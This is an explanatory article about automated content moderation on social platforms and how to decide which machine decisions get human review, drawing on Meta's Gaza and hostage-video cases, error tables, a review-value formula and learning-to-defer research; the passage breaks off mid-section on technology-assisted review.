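# Human review of automated content moderation: where people should step in

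## What do machines decide about online content, and where can a person step in?

Content moderation means setting rules for what people may post on an online platform and acting on posts that break them. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and their competitors ban content such as threats, fraud, nudity and terrorist propaganda. When a platform finds a violation, it may remove the post, cover it with a warning, show it to fewer people or suspend the account. Users once found most violations by reporting posts, which the company's staff then reviewed. Software now finds most violations and, on several of the largest platforms, makes most of the decisions. In automated moderation, software decides whether to leave a post up, remove it, label it, show it to fewer people or send it to a person.

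*An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes how the software developed in stages. In 2007 YouTube announced Content ID, which finds copies of copyrighted material. Two years later Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which finds copies of known child sexual abuse images. Both tools could recognise only material that had already been identified. In 2017 Google began using machine learning to find terrorist videos it had not seen before, and the technique soon spread to other kinds of content. In 2020 two Facebook directors, King and Gotimer, announced in *How We Review Content* that automated systems would be the first to review more content across every type of violation, as they already were for spam.

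### One post's path through a platform

Suppose a user uploads a video of police officers beating a man at a protest. The platform first compares it with a matching bank, a store of images and videos already judged, so that it can treat every later copy the same way. The software turns the file into a hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and searches the bank for the same or a very similar hash. If a match belongs to a banned video, the platform removes the upload, often before anyone has watched it.

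People evade matching by adding a border or visual noise, or by shifting the pitch of the sound, according to *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust and Safety Professional Association. A worse problem, at least for the protest video, is that matching doesn't account for why someone posted the footage. An armed group may post a clip as propaganda, and a human rights group may later use the same clip to document a war crime.

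If the bank holds no match, the video goes to classifiers, trained models that each score how likely a post is to break a given rule. One may score the video for graphic violence and another for hate speech. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model makes the prediction, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to reviewers.

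That second step depends on a threshold, the score above which the system acts on a post without human review. If the threshold were 0.95 and a video had a violence score of 0.97, the system would automatically remove it or add a warning screen. A score of 0.70 might put the video in a queue for review, and at 0.10 nothing would happen. These numbers are invented, but King and Gotimer described the same arrangement at Facebook, where systems could remove a post when a violation was nearly certain and queued less certain cases for the company's teams.

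The video can be reviewed again later if a viewer reports it, or if the platform takes it down and the user who posted it appeals. A report does not guarantee that a person will look at the video. Meta explains on its page about review priorities that software also handles some user reports, and either acts on the post or leaves it alone.

Even in the review queue, a post may now go to a language-model reviewer, a large language model that reads the policy and the post and makes the judgement a human reviewer used to make. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had begun using such models for a second opinion on some posts before acting. Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that AI tools were doing half of Meta's content review tasks by June 2026 and that the company planned to reach 90% by the end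 of the year.

Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well its new moderation systems work. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems misread nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true if the systems do better than people on average but worse in particular languages.

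### Two kinds of error

A wrongful removal, which engineers call a false positive, is action against a post that breaks no rule. A missed violation, or false negative, is a rule-breaking post that the platform leaves up. Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 200 break a rule. With a threshold of 0.9, the software removes 110 posts, of which 100 are violations and 10 are permitted. With a threshold of 0.6, it removes 260 posts, of which 180 are violations and 80 are permitted. The last column of the table shows what happens if the software removes only posts that score above 0.9 and people judge the 150 posts that score between 0.6 and 0.9. It generously assumes that these people never make mistakes.

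| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.6 | People judge 0.6 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Missed violations | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 91% | 69% | 95% |
| Recall | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 99.0% | 99.7% |

Precision is the share of removals that were correct. Recall is the share of all violations that the system caught. Accuracy is the share of all decisions, including decisions to do nothing, that were correct. It is the least useful of the three here because the two thresholds produce very different mistakes but almost the same accuracy. Software that removed nothing would be 98% accurate, because 98% of posts break no rule.

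Platforms' own figures show the same effect. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had an accuracy of 1.00, after rounding, and a recall of 0.52. By those figures, the software missed nearly half the violations despite its near-perfect accuracy.

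### Where a person can act

In the example, 150 human reviews removed most of the errors, but no reviewer saw the 10 permitted posts that scored above 0.9 or the 20 violations that scored below 0.6. To correct those errors, a person has to step in at another point in the process.

Only review before a decision takes effect can fully prevent a wrongful removal. But this review takes time, during which a post left up may do harm and a post hidden by the platform may stop being timely. Most of these reviews cover posts that don't clearly break or follow the rules, though for certain users and posts, Meta also runs a second human review after a post has been judged to break the rules.

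Review after the decision lets the software act at once on dangerous material and a person correct its mistakes later, but the correction is partial. For example, if a platform restores a post about an election after the polls close, people can no longer read it before they vote. For violations the software misses, a later check is often the only one available. If a classifier gives a threat a low score, a person will probably see it only after somebody reports it.

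In an appeal, the affected user chooses which decision gets reviewed and can supply knowledge the platform lacks, such as what a slang word meant or who was joking with whom. The European Commission reports that EU users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own channels since the Digital Services Act took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. The share of reviewed decisions that are reversed is called the overturn rate. It does not measure how often platforms err in general, because people who think a removal was fair have little reason to appeal. Winning an appeal also does not necessarily change the rule or the bank entry that caused the removal.

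A case from Colombia shows the damage that gap can do. In September 2020 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone, drawn to resemble the national police crest. Meta removed it sixteen months later because it had wrongly added the cartoon to a matching bank. The Oversight Board, a body funded by Meta that rules on selected moderation cases and recommends changes, found that 215 users had appealed against removals of the image and that 98% of those appeals succeeded. Even so, the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. A careful review when the cartoon entered the bank would have prevented all those removals, so this is a very productive place for a reviewer, though it helps only with material that people copy. Meta's response to the Board, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes early tests of a tool that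 would use appeals to trace the causes of wrongful removals.

People also set the rules and thresholds, where a single choice can affect millions of posts. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters took content down, and would generally wait for a user report before acting on less serious violations. This is a move towards the first column of the table. Such a change can correct a classifier that removes too much overall, but it cannot separate the protest video from propaganda with the same score. Meta intends to keep people at this level. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reserves jobs for them that include writing policy, training and testing models, and making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Much of this work is on the system rather than on individual posts.

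Finally, people can audit a random sample of posts, including posts the software left alone, and judge each one afresh. Audits can find mistakes that nobody reported or appealed, and reviewers can use them to estimate how common each type of error is. But audits directly help almost none of the people affected by mistakes, and random samples catch few rare errors. After the human review in the example, 20 violations remain among 9,810 posts still up, so a sample of 500 would contain about one violation.

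Audit results can also change when reviewers label content differently. Meta reported an apparent rise in adult nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and attributed it to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta has since begun using AI to help with this measurement too. If similar models make moderation decisions and grade them, mistakes they share may go undetected.

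### How many decisions, and how many without a person

Meta told the Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day when the Board began studying its cross-check program in October 2021. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, notes that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. The Board assumed the 99% rate for the calculation.

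Meta has since published its own error counts, reporting more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025 (Nightingale, *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*). That is roughly 570,000 a day in total. Meta prefers to express these errors as a share of everything people post, which is hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and by that measure wrongful removals are below 0.1%. The error rate is much higher as a share of removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one removal in 11 or 12 was wrong.

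Other platforms work at a similar scale. The table shows the actions each platform took on its own initiative in the EU in the second half of 2025 for breaches of its terms, and the precision and recall it claimed for its automated systems. Trujillo and colleagues compiled the figures.

| Platform | Actions (millions) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Pinterest | 184.3 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
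| Facebook | 171.8 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 55.9 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 30.0 | 0.86 | 0.002 |
| X | 20.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

These figures are self-reported and hard to compare. YouTube's low recall seems more likely to reflect a difference in how the company counted than software that misses nearly every violation in user content.

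The share of decisions made without a person is clearest at TikTok. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically, with no human review. Worldwide, it took down 184 million videos in the first quarter, 178 million of them through automated detection, and reinstated 8.8 million, according to IT-Online. The removals were about 0.5% of uploads, which implies about 37 billion uploads in three months.

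Other platforms' records conflict. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summary reports but marked none of their individual decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, yet made them on the day the posts appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects platforms' explanations of individual decisions. Over six months in 2026, it recorded 3.8 billion decisions, 43% of them fully automated. This overall figure is a poor guide to social media because most entries in the database are product listings that Google Shopping took down, as Maynard points out in *DSA statements of reasons*.

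TikTok's moderator count for the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). Checking every removal would have given each of the remaining moderators about 28,000 cases in six months, not counting posts that stayed up.

### Who goes first in the queue

With so few reviewers, the order of the queue largely determines which posts they see. Meta names three main factors: severity (how likely the post is to lead to harm, online or offline), virality (how quickly people are sharing it), and the likelihood that it breaks the rules. Meta's page does not give their weights. A possible call to violence that is spreading fast should come before an almost certain insult that twenty people have seen, even though the insult is more likely to break the rules.

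This is a simple form of targeted review, which means spending limited reviewer time on the decisions that are most likely to be wrong or have the most at stake. Meta adopted it because reviewers had been spending the vast majority of their time on user reports, many about trivial or clearly permitted posts. The ordering also affects the software, since Meta trains its systems on reviewers' decisions and they learn most about the kinds of post that reach the front of the queue.

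All three factors concern the harm a post may do if it stays up. None covers what the public loses if a permitted post is removed. The protest video would move up this queue because it is violent and spreading, but its value as evidence against the police would not affect its position.

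## Why aim human review at some decisions and not others?

In the second week of November 2023, during Israel's ground offensive in northern Gaza, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital. It showed injured and lifeless people on the ground, including children, one with a severe head wound. The caption blamed the Israeli army and tagged news and human rights organisations. Meta's software removed the video under the rule on violent and graphic content, then rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers were highly confident that the video broke the rule. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, nobody at Meta looked at the post at either stage.

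Meta had made its software more aggressive a few weeks earlier. On 7 October, Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed an estimated 1,200 people, and its fighters took about 240 hostages. Israel began its military campaign in Gaza immediately afterwards. Violent material spread widely on Meta's platforms, and in the first three days the company removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items, UPI (2023) reported. Meta responded by lowering its removal thresholds for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying in posts from Israel and Gaza, in every language. It meant the change to be temporary but had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

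The Board did not publish the thresholds, but figures for a related filter, which hides comments rather than removing posts, suggest how far Meta was willing to lower them. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited these figures from the Wall Street Journal in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that December. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only when its software was 80% certain. After the attack, it lowered the threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. If the scores were accurate probabilities, three out of four comments scored at exactly 25% would have broken no rule.

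Meta restored the hospital video, behind a warning screen, after the Board picked the case. Meta said it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which the rule banned outside medical settings. It added that even if the video did, the post should have stayed up with a warning because the user had shared it to raise awareness. The Board agreed. It accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not a policy of erring towards removal when footage may document war crimes. Journalists had little access to Gaza, so the public depended heavily on what residents posted. The Board also observed that by November Meta no longer faced the problem of 7 October, when attackers were broadcasting atrocities on social media.

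The Board blamed insufficient human oversight and said that the lower threshold may have made matters worse. The classifiers were highly confident about this video, though, so it might have been removed under the old threshold too.

Meta's one safeguard was to withhold strikes, the penalties that build up towards an account suspension, when a matching bank triggered a removal. In a public statement reprinted in Daily News Egypt's *Meta’s Community Safety Efforts*, Meta acknowledged that the surge would lead to wrongful removals and presented the measure as a way to limit the damage. The Board thought it helped but was not enough. Withholding a strike lets the user go on posting, but other people still can't see the removed video.

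The Board decided a second case alongside this one, about a Facebook video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they drove her away on 7 October. The user posted it about a week later and urged people to watch it to understand the attack. Meta had put a copy of the footage in a matching bank, and its software removed the post. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision explains that the software applied the rule correctly, because Meta banned images of the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, whatever the poster's purpose.

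The Board thought that ban was right for the first days, when Hamas was circulating hostage videos and more seemed likely to follow. But the hostages' families soon began sharing the footage to demand their release, and Meta decided to allow it with a warning screen. From about 20 October, it allowed the footage only from accounts in cross-check, the program that guarantees some users an extra human review. Meta was unsure it had enough reviewers to extend the exception to everyone. It did so on 16 November, but only for new posts. The Board overturned the removal and said Meta had moved too slowly.

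Failures like this led Michael McConnell, a Stanford law professor and co-chair of the Board, to tell WIRED in December 2023 that platforms should assign human reviewers where automated mistakes are most frequent and where public interest is high. Meta's review queue already prioritises posts that may do serious harm if they stay up. Under McConnell's proposal, platforms would also consider what the public loses when a post comes down.

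### The argument, premise by premise

The proposal rests on four premises:

1. Reviewer time is scarce, so a platform cannot have a person check every decision.
2. Mistakes cluster in kinds of content that the platform can recognise.
3. Some mistakes cost far more than others.
4. Reviewers correct the mistakes in the chosen cases often enough to be worth their time.

If all four hold, a platform gets more from its reviewers by sending them to costly clusters of error than by spreading them evenly.

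**Scarcity.** Human review is scarce partly because of budgets, not just the volume of content. Spending one minute on each of the 795,000 items from the first three days of the war would have taken about 550 people working eight-hour shifts. Meta can afford that many, but it would struggle to find them overnight with the right languages and a working knowledge of its rules. The figure also excludes posts that reviewers would have had to check but leave alone. The premise that reviewers are scarce is therefore safest in a sudden crisis, and the slow extension of the hostage exception is direct evidence for it. It would be false if a platform could afford a competent person for every decision worth checking. It would also matter much less if language models became as good as competent people at reviewing hard cases, because they are cheap to run.

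Some of the best evidence that moderation errors cluster comes from the Israel-Hamas war. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reported that Meta's tools struggled with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic and sometimes lacked enough Hebrew data to work well. Yet Meta made its largest cut to the confidence its software needed to hide a comment in the Palestinian territories, so it relied most on the software in a place where it worked poorly in the local language.

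Mistakes also cluster in posts that condemn or document what a rule forbids. In July 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) posted a video with an Arabic caption accusing Hamas-led groups of war crimes, and Meta's software removed it under the policy against dangerous organisations. Formal appeals failed, and Human Rights Watch got the video back only through informal contact. In a wider report on the treatment of posts about Palestine, Human Rights Watch identified six patterns of undue censorship, each recurring at least 100 times. The report cannot show how common these mistakes are among all removals, because it started from cases that people had reported.

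Once a platform knows about a cluster of mistakes, having people review those decisions can add little work. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes a picture that an Instagram user in Brazil posted to teach people the symptoms of breast cancer. A classifier removed it as nudity, although it had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved the software's ability to detect such signals. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed, or about 83 a day worldwide. The Board doesn't report how many of these posts reviewers left up, so it isn't clear how many mistakes the change prevented.

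Aiming human review at some decisions assumes that mistakes cluster and that platforms can recognise the clusters before they cause harm. The second assumption is more doubtful, since the breast cancer problem came to light through a user's appeal and the hospital video through the Board.

Some mistaken removals do more harm than others. Removing a joke annoys the person who made it, but removing footage of a bombed hospital may deprive investigators of evidence. It may also do more immediate harm. Another Board member, Kenji Yoshino, pointed out in the National Constitution Center's *Meet the Facebook Supreme Court* (2024) that both videos could help people find missing relatives.

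Missed violations also vary in how much harm they do. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* describes a volunteer who had given a television interview about menstrual health. Someone used AI to turn the footage into a video ridiculing the volunteer. Meta automatically closed a user's report and the appeal, and removed the video as bullying only after the Oversight Board stepped in. If a platform chose cases for human review only by the public value of removed posts, it would never send a reviewer to a case like this.

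Few people would treat a lost joke and lost evidence of a war crime alike, even if they believe every user has the same claim to have the rules applied correctly. A more plausible objection to prioritising some decisions is that nobody can rank the harm from mistakes fairly. A platform that tries may end up favouring prominent people, and the hostage exception gives this worry some support. The Board objected that Meta had described cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes and then used it to give selected accounts looser rules. But this is mainly an objection to ranking speakers. Meta could have offered the exception first to posts that named a hostage and called for their release, whoever had posted them.

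**Correction.** An example shows why this premise depends on errors being clustered. Suppose reviewers can check 10,000 removals. Overall, 9% of removals are wrong, but in one cluster 40% are. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful removals they see and mistakenly restore 5% of the posts that did break a rule. These figures are all invented except the 9%, which is close to the rate Meta reports for Facebook.

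| | 10,000 removals at random | 10,000 from the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals among them | 900 | 4,000 |
| Wrongful removals put right | 720 | 3,200 |
| Violations mistakenly restored | 455 | 300 |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 265 | 2,900 |

The same reviewers achieve eleven times as much in the cluster with the same amount of work. If fewer than about 6% of the removals in a group were wrong, these reviewers would introduce more mistakes than they fixed.

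Reviewers can correct software that misapplies a rule, but they also have to follow the rules themselves. An accurate reviewer in mid-October 2023 would have upheld the removal of the hostage video, because the rule allowed no exceptions. A reviewer might have removed the hospital video too. Meta told its reviewers to follow the letter of its bans, and the ban on visible internal organs made no exception for raising awareness, so a reviewer who thought they saw organs in the video was supposed to take it down. It's therefore far from certain that ordinary human review would have kept either video up.

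### Three rival uses of the same effort

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that targeted review works better than untargeted review. A platform could still do better by putting the same effort into handling appeals, auditing its software or rewriting its rules.

A platform could instead have a person review every decision that users contest. If it chooses which decisions to review, it has to predict its own mistakes, and it is likely to overlook the communities it understands least. Appeals avoid this problem because the people affected point out the mistakes themselves, as the user who posted the hospital video did. Guaranteeing human review also treats users alike, since nobody has to show that their post matters to the public.

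Having people review every appeal would take a lot of work, though less than the volume suggests. The Oversight Board reports that in February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules alone. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 730 full-time reviewers a month. Many would probably need more than a minute. Eight in ten users who appealed used a new option to explain their post. Of these, one in three said it was a joke and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. Checking such claims takes some knowledge of the context.

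Cost aside, a guarantee of this kind doesn't help people who never appeal or catch violations that nobody reports. It also requires reviewers to spend as much time on a spammer's hopeless appeal as on a journalist's good one. The Board itself has asked for less. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Board recommended more effective appeals against disabled accounts, with human review in the difficult cases. That is targeted review applied to appeals, and someone still has to work out which cases are difficult.

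**Full automation with statistical audits.** On this view, people should stop judging individual posts and instead audit samples of the software's decisions, retraining it when its accuracy drops. Wherever a model makes fewer mistakes than a reviewer would, sending the post to the reviewer costs money and makes the decision worse. The classifiers of 2023 could not weigh a caption against a rule's purpose, but a language model can at least attempt it. Meta (2026) reports that in early tests one of its newer systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages.

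The Board's co-chairs see some merit in this. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. They also asked for regular audits of real performance, independent oversight, and published test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

That last request is the important one, because a good average can hide a concentration of errors. Meta's comparison of its systems with human reviewers gives only an average, and Infobae found no account of which languages the tests covered. A random sample of Meta's decisions would contain very few videos from any one war. Auditors could sample more posts from Gaza, but they would then be choosing posts where mistakes are likely and harmful, which is McConnell's proposal applied to audits. According to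 The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta also trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers. Over time, as reviewers leave, the models will have fewer new decisions to learn from, especially about events unlike anything in the old data.

**Better rules and system design.** This alternative explains the two cases best. Before the hospital video reached the software, people at Meta had lowered a threshold and left it low, and had written a ban without the exception that the policy's stated purpose called for. They had also let a classifier score settle an appeal against a classifier's decision. The Board added that the software did not seem able to use context to decide when to put a warning screen on graphic footage, and the Board was unsure whether the classifiers could pass such a post to a person. Fixing any one of these faults would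 have affected every similar post. Only changing the rule could help in the case of the hostage video.

Correcting a single case can leave similar errors uncorrected. Meta's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) describes the removal of a video as an error, notes that the video is back up, and closes the matter because the Oversight Board made no formal recommendations. Meta also put another copy of the video in a matching bank so that identical posts would stay up behind a warning, but that helped only with copies of that video.

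Better rules still require reviewers, and sometimes more of them. While Meta banned all footage of the kidnappings, a matching bank could enforce the rule alone. Once the rule allowed footage that condemned the attack or called for a hostage's release, somebody had to judge why each person had posted it, and Meta held the exception back because it didn't have enough reviewers. Designers also need to learn when a rule is failing. In the breast cancer and hospital cases, people found the fault by looking closely at a single post. But Meta changed the hostage rule after it noticed a wider shift in why people were sharing the footage.

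When a clear rule would fix a known fault, such as a threshold that has been left too low, redesigning the system should come before adding human review. Targeted review is most useful when the right decision depends on context that the software misses, or when events move faster than anyone can rewrite the rules.

### When the two tests disagree

McConnell's proposal has two tests for human review, frequent mistakes and high public interest. War footage from Gaza may well have met both, which makes it an easy case, but many other posts meet only one.

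Suppose a platform has removed 1,000 jokes between friends as bullying and 1,000 war videos as graphic violence, and has time to review only one group. It estimates that 30% of the joke removals were wrong but only 5% of the video removals. Perfect reviewers would restore 300 jokes or 50 videos, so reviewing the videos is better only if one video is worth more than six jokes. Most people would probably agree that it is, but the proposal includes no ratio for weighing one against the other, and a platform needs one, or an equivalent formula, to order its review queue.

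The fallible reviewers from the earlier table make the choice harder. Among the videos, they would correct 40 wrongful removals but mistakenly restore about 48 videos that did break the rules. Whether that is a good use of their time depends on how harmful it is to show a banned video compared with losing a legitimate one. It may be worthwhile if the banned videos are merely gory, but probably not if some are execution footage that an armed group wants people to see. In that case, the platform would need reviewers with more expertise before sending any videos for review.

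## How can a platform work out which decisions are worth a reviewer's time?

A platform that has time to review either jokes or war videos, but not both, has to weigh common, minor mistakes against rare, serious ones. It can do this by estimating how much harm one review would prevent, subtracting the harm the review might cause, and dividing by the time the review takes.

### The value of one review

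Reviewing an automated decision prevents p × c × Hw of harm on average, where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, c is the chance that a reviewer notices and corrects a wrong decision, and Hw is the harm a wrong decision does if it stands.

Reviewers also spoil some decisions that were right. The software is right with a chance of 1 − p, and f is the chance that a reviewer reverses it anyway. If such a reversal does harm Hr, the average review causes (1 − p) × f × Hr of harm. Waiting can do harm too, for example when a platform hides a post until someone has checked it, so D stands for the harm of delay. With t for the minutes a review takes:

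value per minute = (p × c × Hw − (1 − p) × f × Hr − D) / t

Harm has no natural unit, but ranking decisions requires only relative values, so the harm of wrongly removing an ordinary message can be set to 1. The table applies the formula to three groups of decisions. All the figures are invented, including the values of c (0.85) and f (0.10), which are the same for every group. D is zero because the software acts immediately and a person checks its decision afterwards.

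| | Messages removed as spam | War footage removed as graphic violence | Celebrity posts left up as clearly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the software is wrong (p) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Harm if a wrong decision stands (Hw) | 1 | 50 | 30 |
| Harm if a right decision is reversed (Hr) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Minutes per review (t) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Harm prevented per review | 0.38 | 8.50 | 0.51 |
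| Harm caused per review | 0.06 | 0.80 | 1.96 |
| Value per minute | 0.33 | 1.9 | −1.45 |

Ranking by uncertainty alone would put spam first, because the software's decisions about spam are close to chance. In an hour, a reviewer could check 60 spam removals and correct about 23 mistakes, or check 15 war videos and correct two or three. The hour spent on war videos would still be worth nearly six times as much.

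Reviewing the celebrity posts does more harm than good. The software makes two mistakes in every 100 of these posts, while reviewers would take down about ten that broke no rule. Review would do more good than harm if the software were wrong more than about 7% of the time, or if reviewers reversed fewer than about 2.6% of its correct decisions. A platform worried about these posts needs more careful reviewers, and should not send the posts for review until it has them.

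Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but rough estimates are often enough to rank the decisions. With the other figures unchanged, war footage stays ahead of spam as long as losing a war video is more than about 12 times as bad as losing an ordinary message, so people who put the figure at 30 and people who put it at 100 can agree on which to review first. Errors in several estimates can combine to change the ranking, though. If p and Hw for war footage were both half what the platform thought, war footage would drop just below spam.

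Hw covers only the harm that a correction can still prevent, so it shrinks as a post ages. A platform would also count the public's interest in a post as part of Hw. It can estimate p from audits, appeals and signals from the models.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers from AI assistants with a similar formula. It multiplies the risk of an error by how easily someone could correct it and by its impact, then divides by the cost of review. The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Whether answers were ranked by risk alone or by review value, almost every review went to a wrong answer. But only about 43 of the errors chosen by risk could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 of those chosen by review value. The researchers planted the errors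 and decided for themselves how correctable each type was, so the test is weak evidence of how large the gain would be in a real queue.

Their value ranking also left more serious harm uncorrected, because the worst errors tended to be the hardest to fix. A platform that also multiplied by c might keep passing over its hardest cases. It can avoid this by calculating a separate value for each kind of reviewer. Suppose a reviewer who can't read the caption corrects 30% of wrongful removals of war footage and reverses 30% of correct removals. That review is worth 0.15 a minute, less than checking spam. A review by a specialist who corrects 90% and reverses 5% is worth 0.86 a minute, even if each case takes ten minutes.

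### From thresholds to learning to defer

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, trace the mathematics of handing decisions to people back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 and 1970 studied classifiers that could decline to answer at a fixed cost. Under Chow's reject rule, if a mistake costs $10 and a review costs $1, the machine should decide alone when its chance of being wrong is below 10% and hand over the case otherwise. This is the review-value formula when reviewers never err, every mistake does equal harm and there is no wait for review.

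Platforms usually apply the idea with two thresholds on s, the chance that a post breaks a rule. Suppose a review counts as a loss of 1, a missed violation as 10 and a wrongful removal as 20. The expected loss is then 10 × s for leaving the post up and 20 × (1 − s) for removing it. A review is worthwhile only when both exceed 1, so the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.95.

The thresholds therefore reflect a judgement about harm, whether or not anyone at the platform made it deliberately. If the platform rated the harm of a wrongful removal at 4 instead of 20, the upper threshold would fall to 0.75 and the software would remove many more posts by itself.

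Some platforms need only one of the two thresholds at a time, as Son, Lew and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, a paper from the South Korean company Hyperconnect. When users have reported a post, the software can remove it if the violation is clear and otherwise pass it to a person. For new posts that nobody has reported, the software can skip the clearly harmless ones and people can check the rest. The researchers suggest letting software act alone only where its precision at least matches that of human reviewers, then automating as many decisions as that limit allows. They also warn that each classifier needs its own threshold, because a score of 0.42 may be high for one and low for another.

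Giving every review the same penalty ignores that people are better at some cases than others. Learning to defer accounts for this by training a system on past cases with the machine's answer, a reviewer's answer and the correct one. In versions that allow for human error, training minimises the sum of the machine's mistakes on the cases it keeps, people's mistakes on the cases it hands over, and a penalty for asking them. Such a system might keep a doubtful case that reviewers also tend to get wrong, and hand over one that the machine is more confident about but reviewers reliably get right. The method's practical weakness is that somebody first has to establish the correct answers.

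Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tackle a simpler version of this problem for language-model reviewers. Their router predicts whether the language model is wrong, but not whether a person would be right. It uses the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and two special answers the model could choose when it could not decide, one for missing evidence and one for cases the rule did not cover. They propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and gaps in the rules to the people who write the rules.

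The researchers tested the router with nine language models on 1,680 English texts, 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, or both. They compared it with methods that used a single signal, such as the gap in probability between the model's top two answers. Compared with the best single-signal method, the router cut the number of escalated answers for GPT-4o mini on the texts from 331 to 148 and the reported cost from $132 to $38. On the videos, it cut the same model's reported cost from $37 to $22, but for three open-weight models it did no better than the best single-signal method.

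Those dollar figures overstate the benefit. The cost formula adds an amount for each error the system misses and subtracts the same amount for each error it catches, so every catch counts twice. The published numbers for GPT-4o mini on the texts imply that roughly 100 of the 148 escalated answers were wrong. If each error counts once, reviews and missed errors cost about $123, against $127 for trusting the model every time. The router still costs far less than its best rival, which comes to about $219 on the same basis.

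The saving over no review is small because Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error. At that ratio, escalation saves money only when at least about two in three escalated answers are wrong. The researchers estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose. That may suit a company selling moderation services, but it is a poor measure of what the public loses when a platform removes evidence of a war crime.

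All these methods depend on a good estimate of p, and the usual signals fail to flag errors that a model makes with confidence. In tests on financial questions where people could review a fifth of the answers, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that routing by signals in a model's output caught only 7–25% of its confident errors. Picking answers at random would have caught about 20%. Meta's removal of the Al-Shifa hospital video was a confident error, so a threshold on the classifier's score would not have sent it to a person.

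### Searching a large collection

Lawyers faced a similar shortage of reviewers before most platforms did. In a big lawsuit, one side may have to find nearly every relevant document in an enormous archive, and lawyers' time is expensive. Technology-assisted review reduces how much they have to read. People label a small batch of documents, a model learns from the labels and picks the next batch, and the cycle repeats. The lawyers either continue until they have found enough, or stop training the model and read documents in the order of its final ranking.

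Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, tried this on 115,737 comments from Wikipedia discussions and 61,232 exchanges from the question-and-answer site ASKfm. They aimed to find 80% of the items containing a given type of abuse. They measured the work required as the number of items people labelled during training plus the number reviewers would still have to read, starting at the top of the ranking, to reach 80%.

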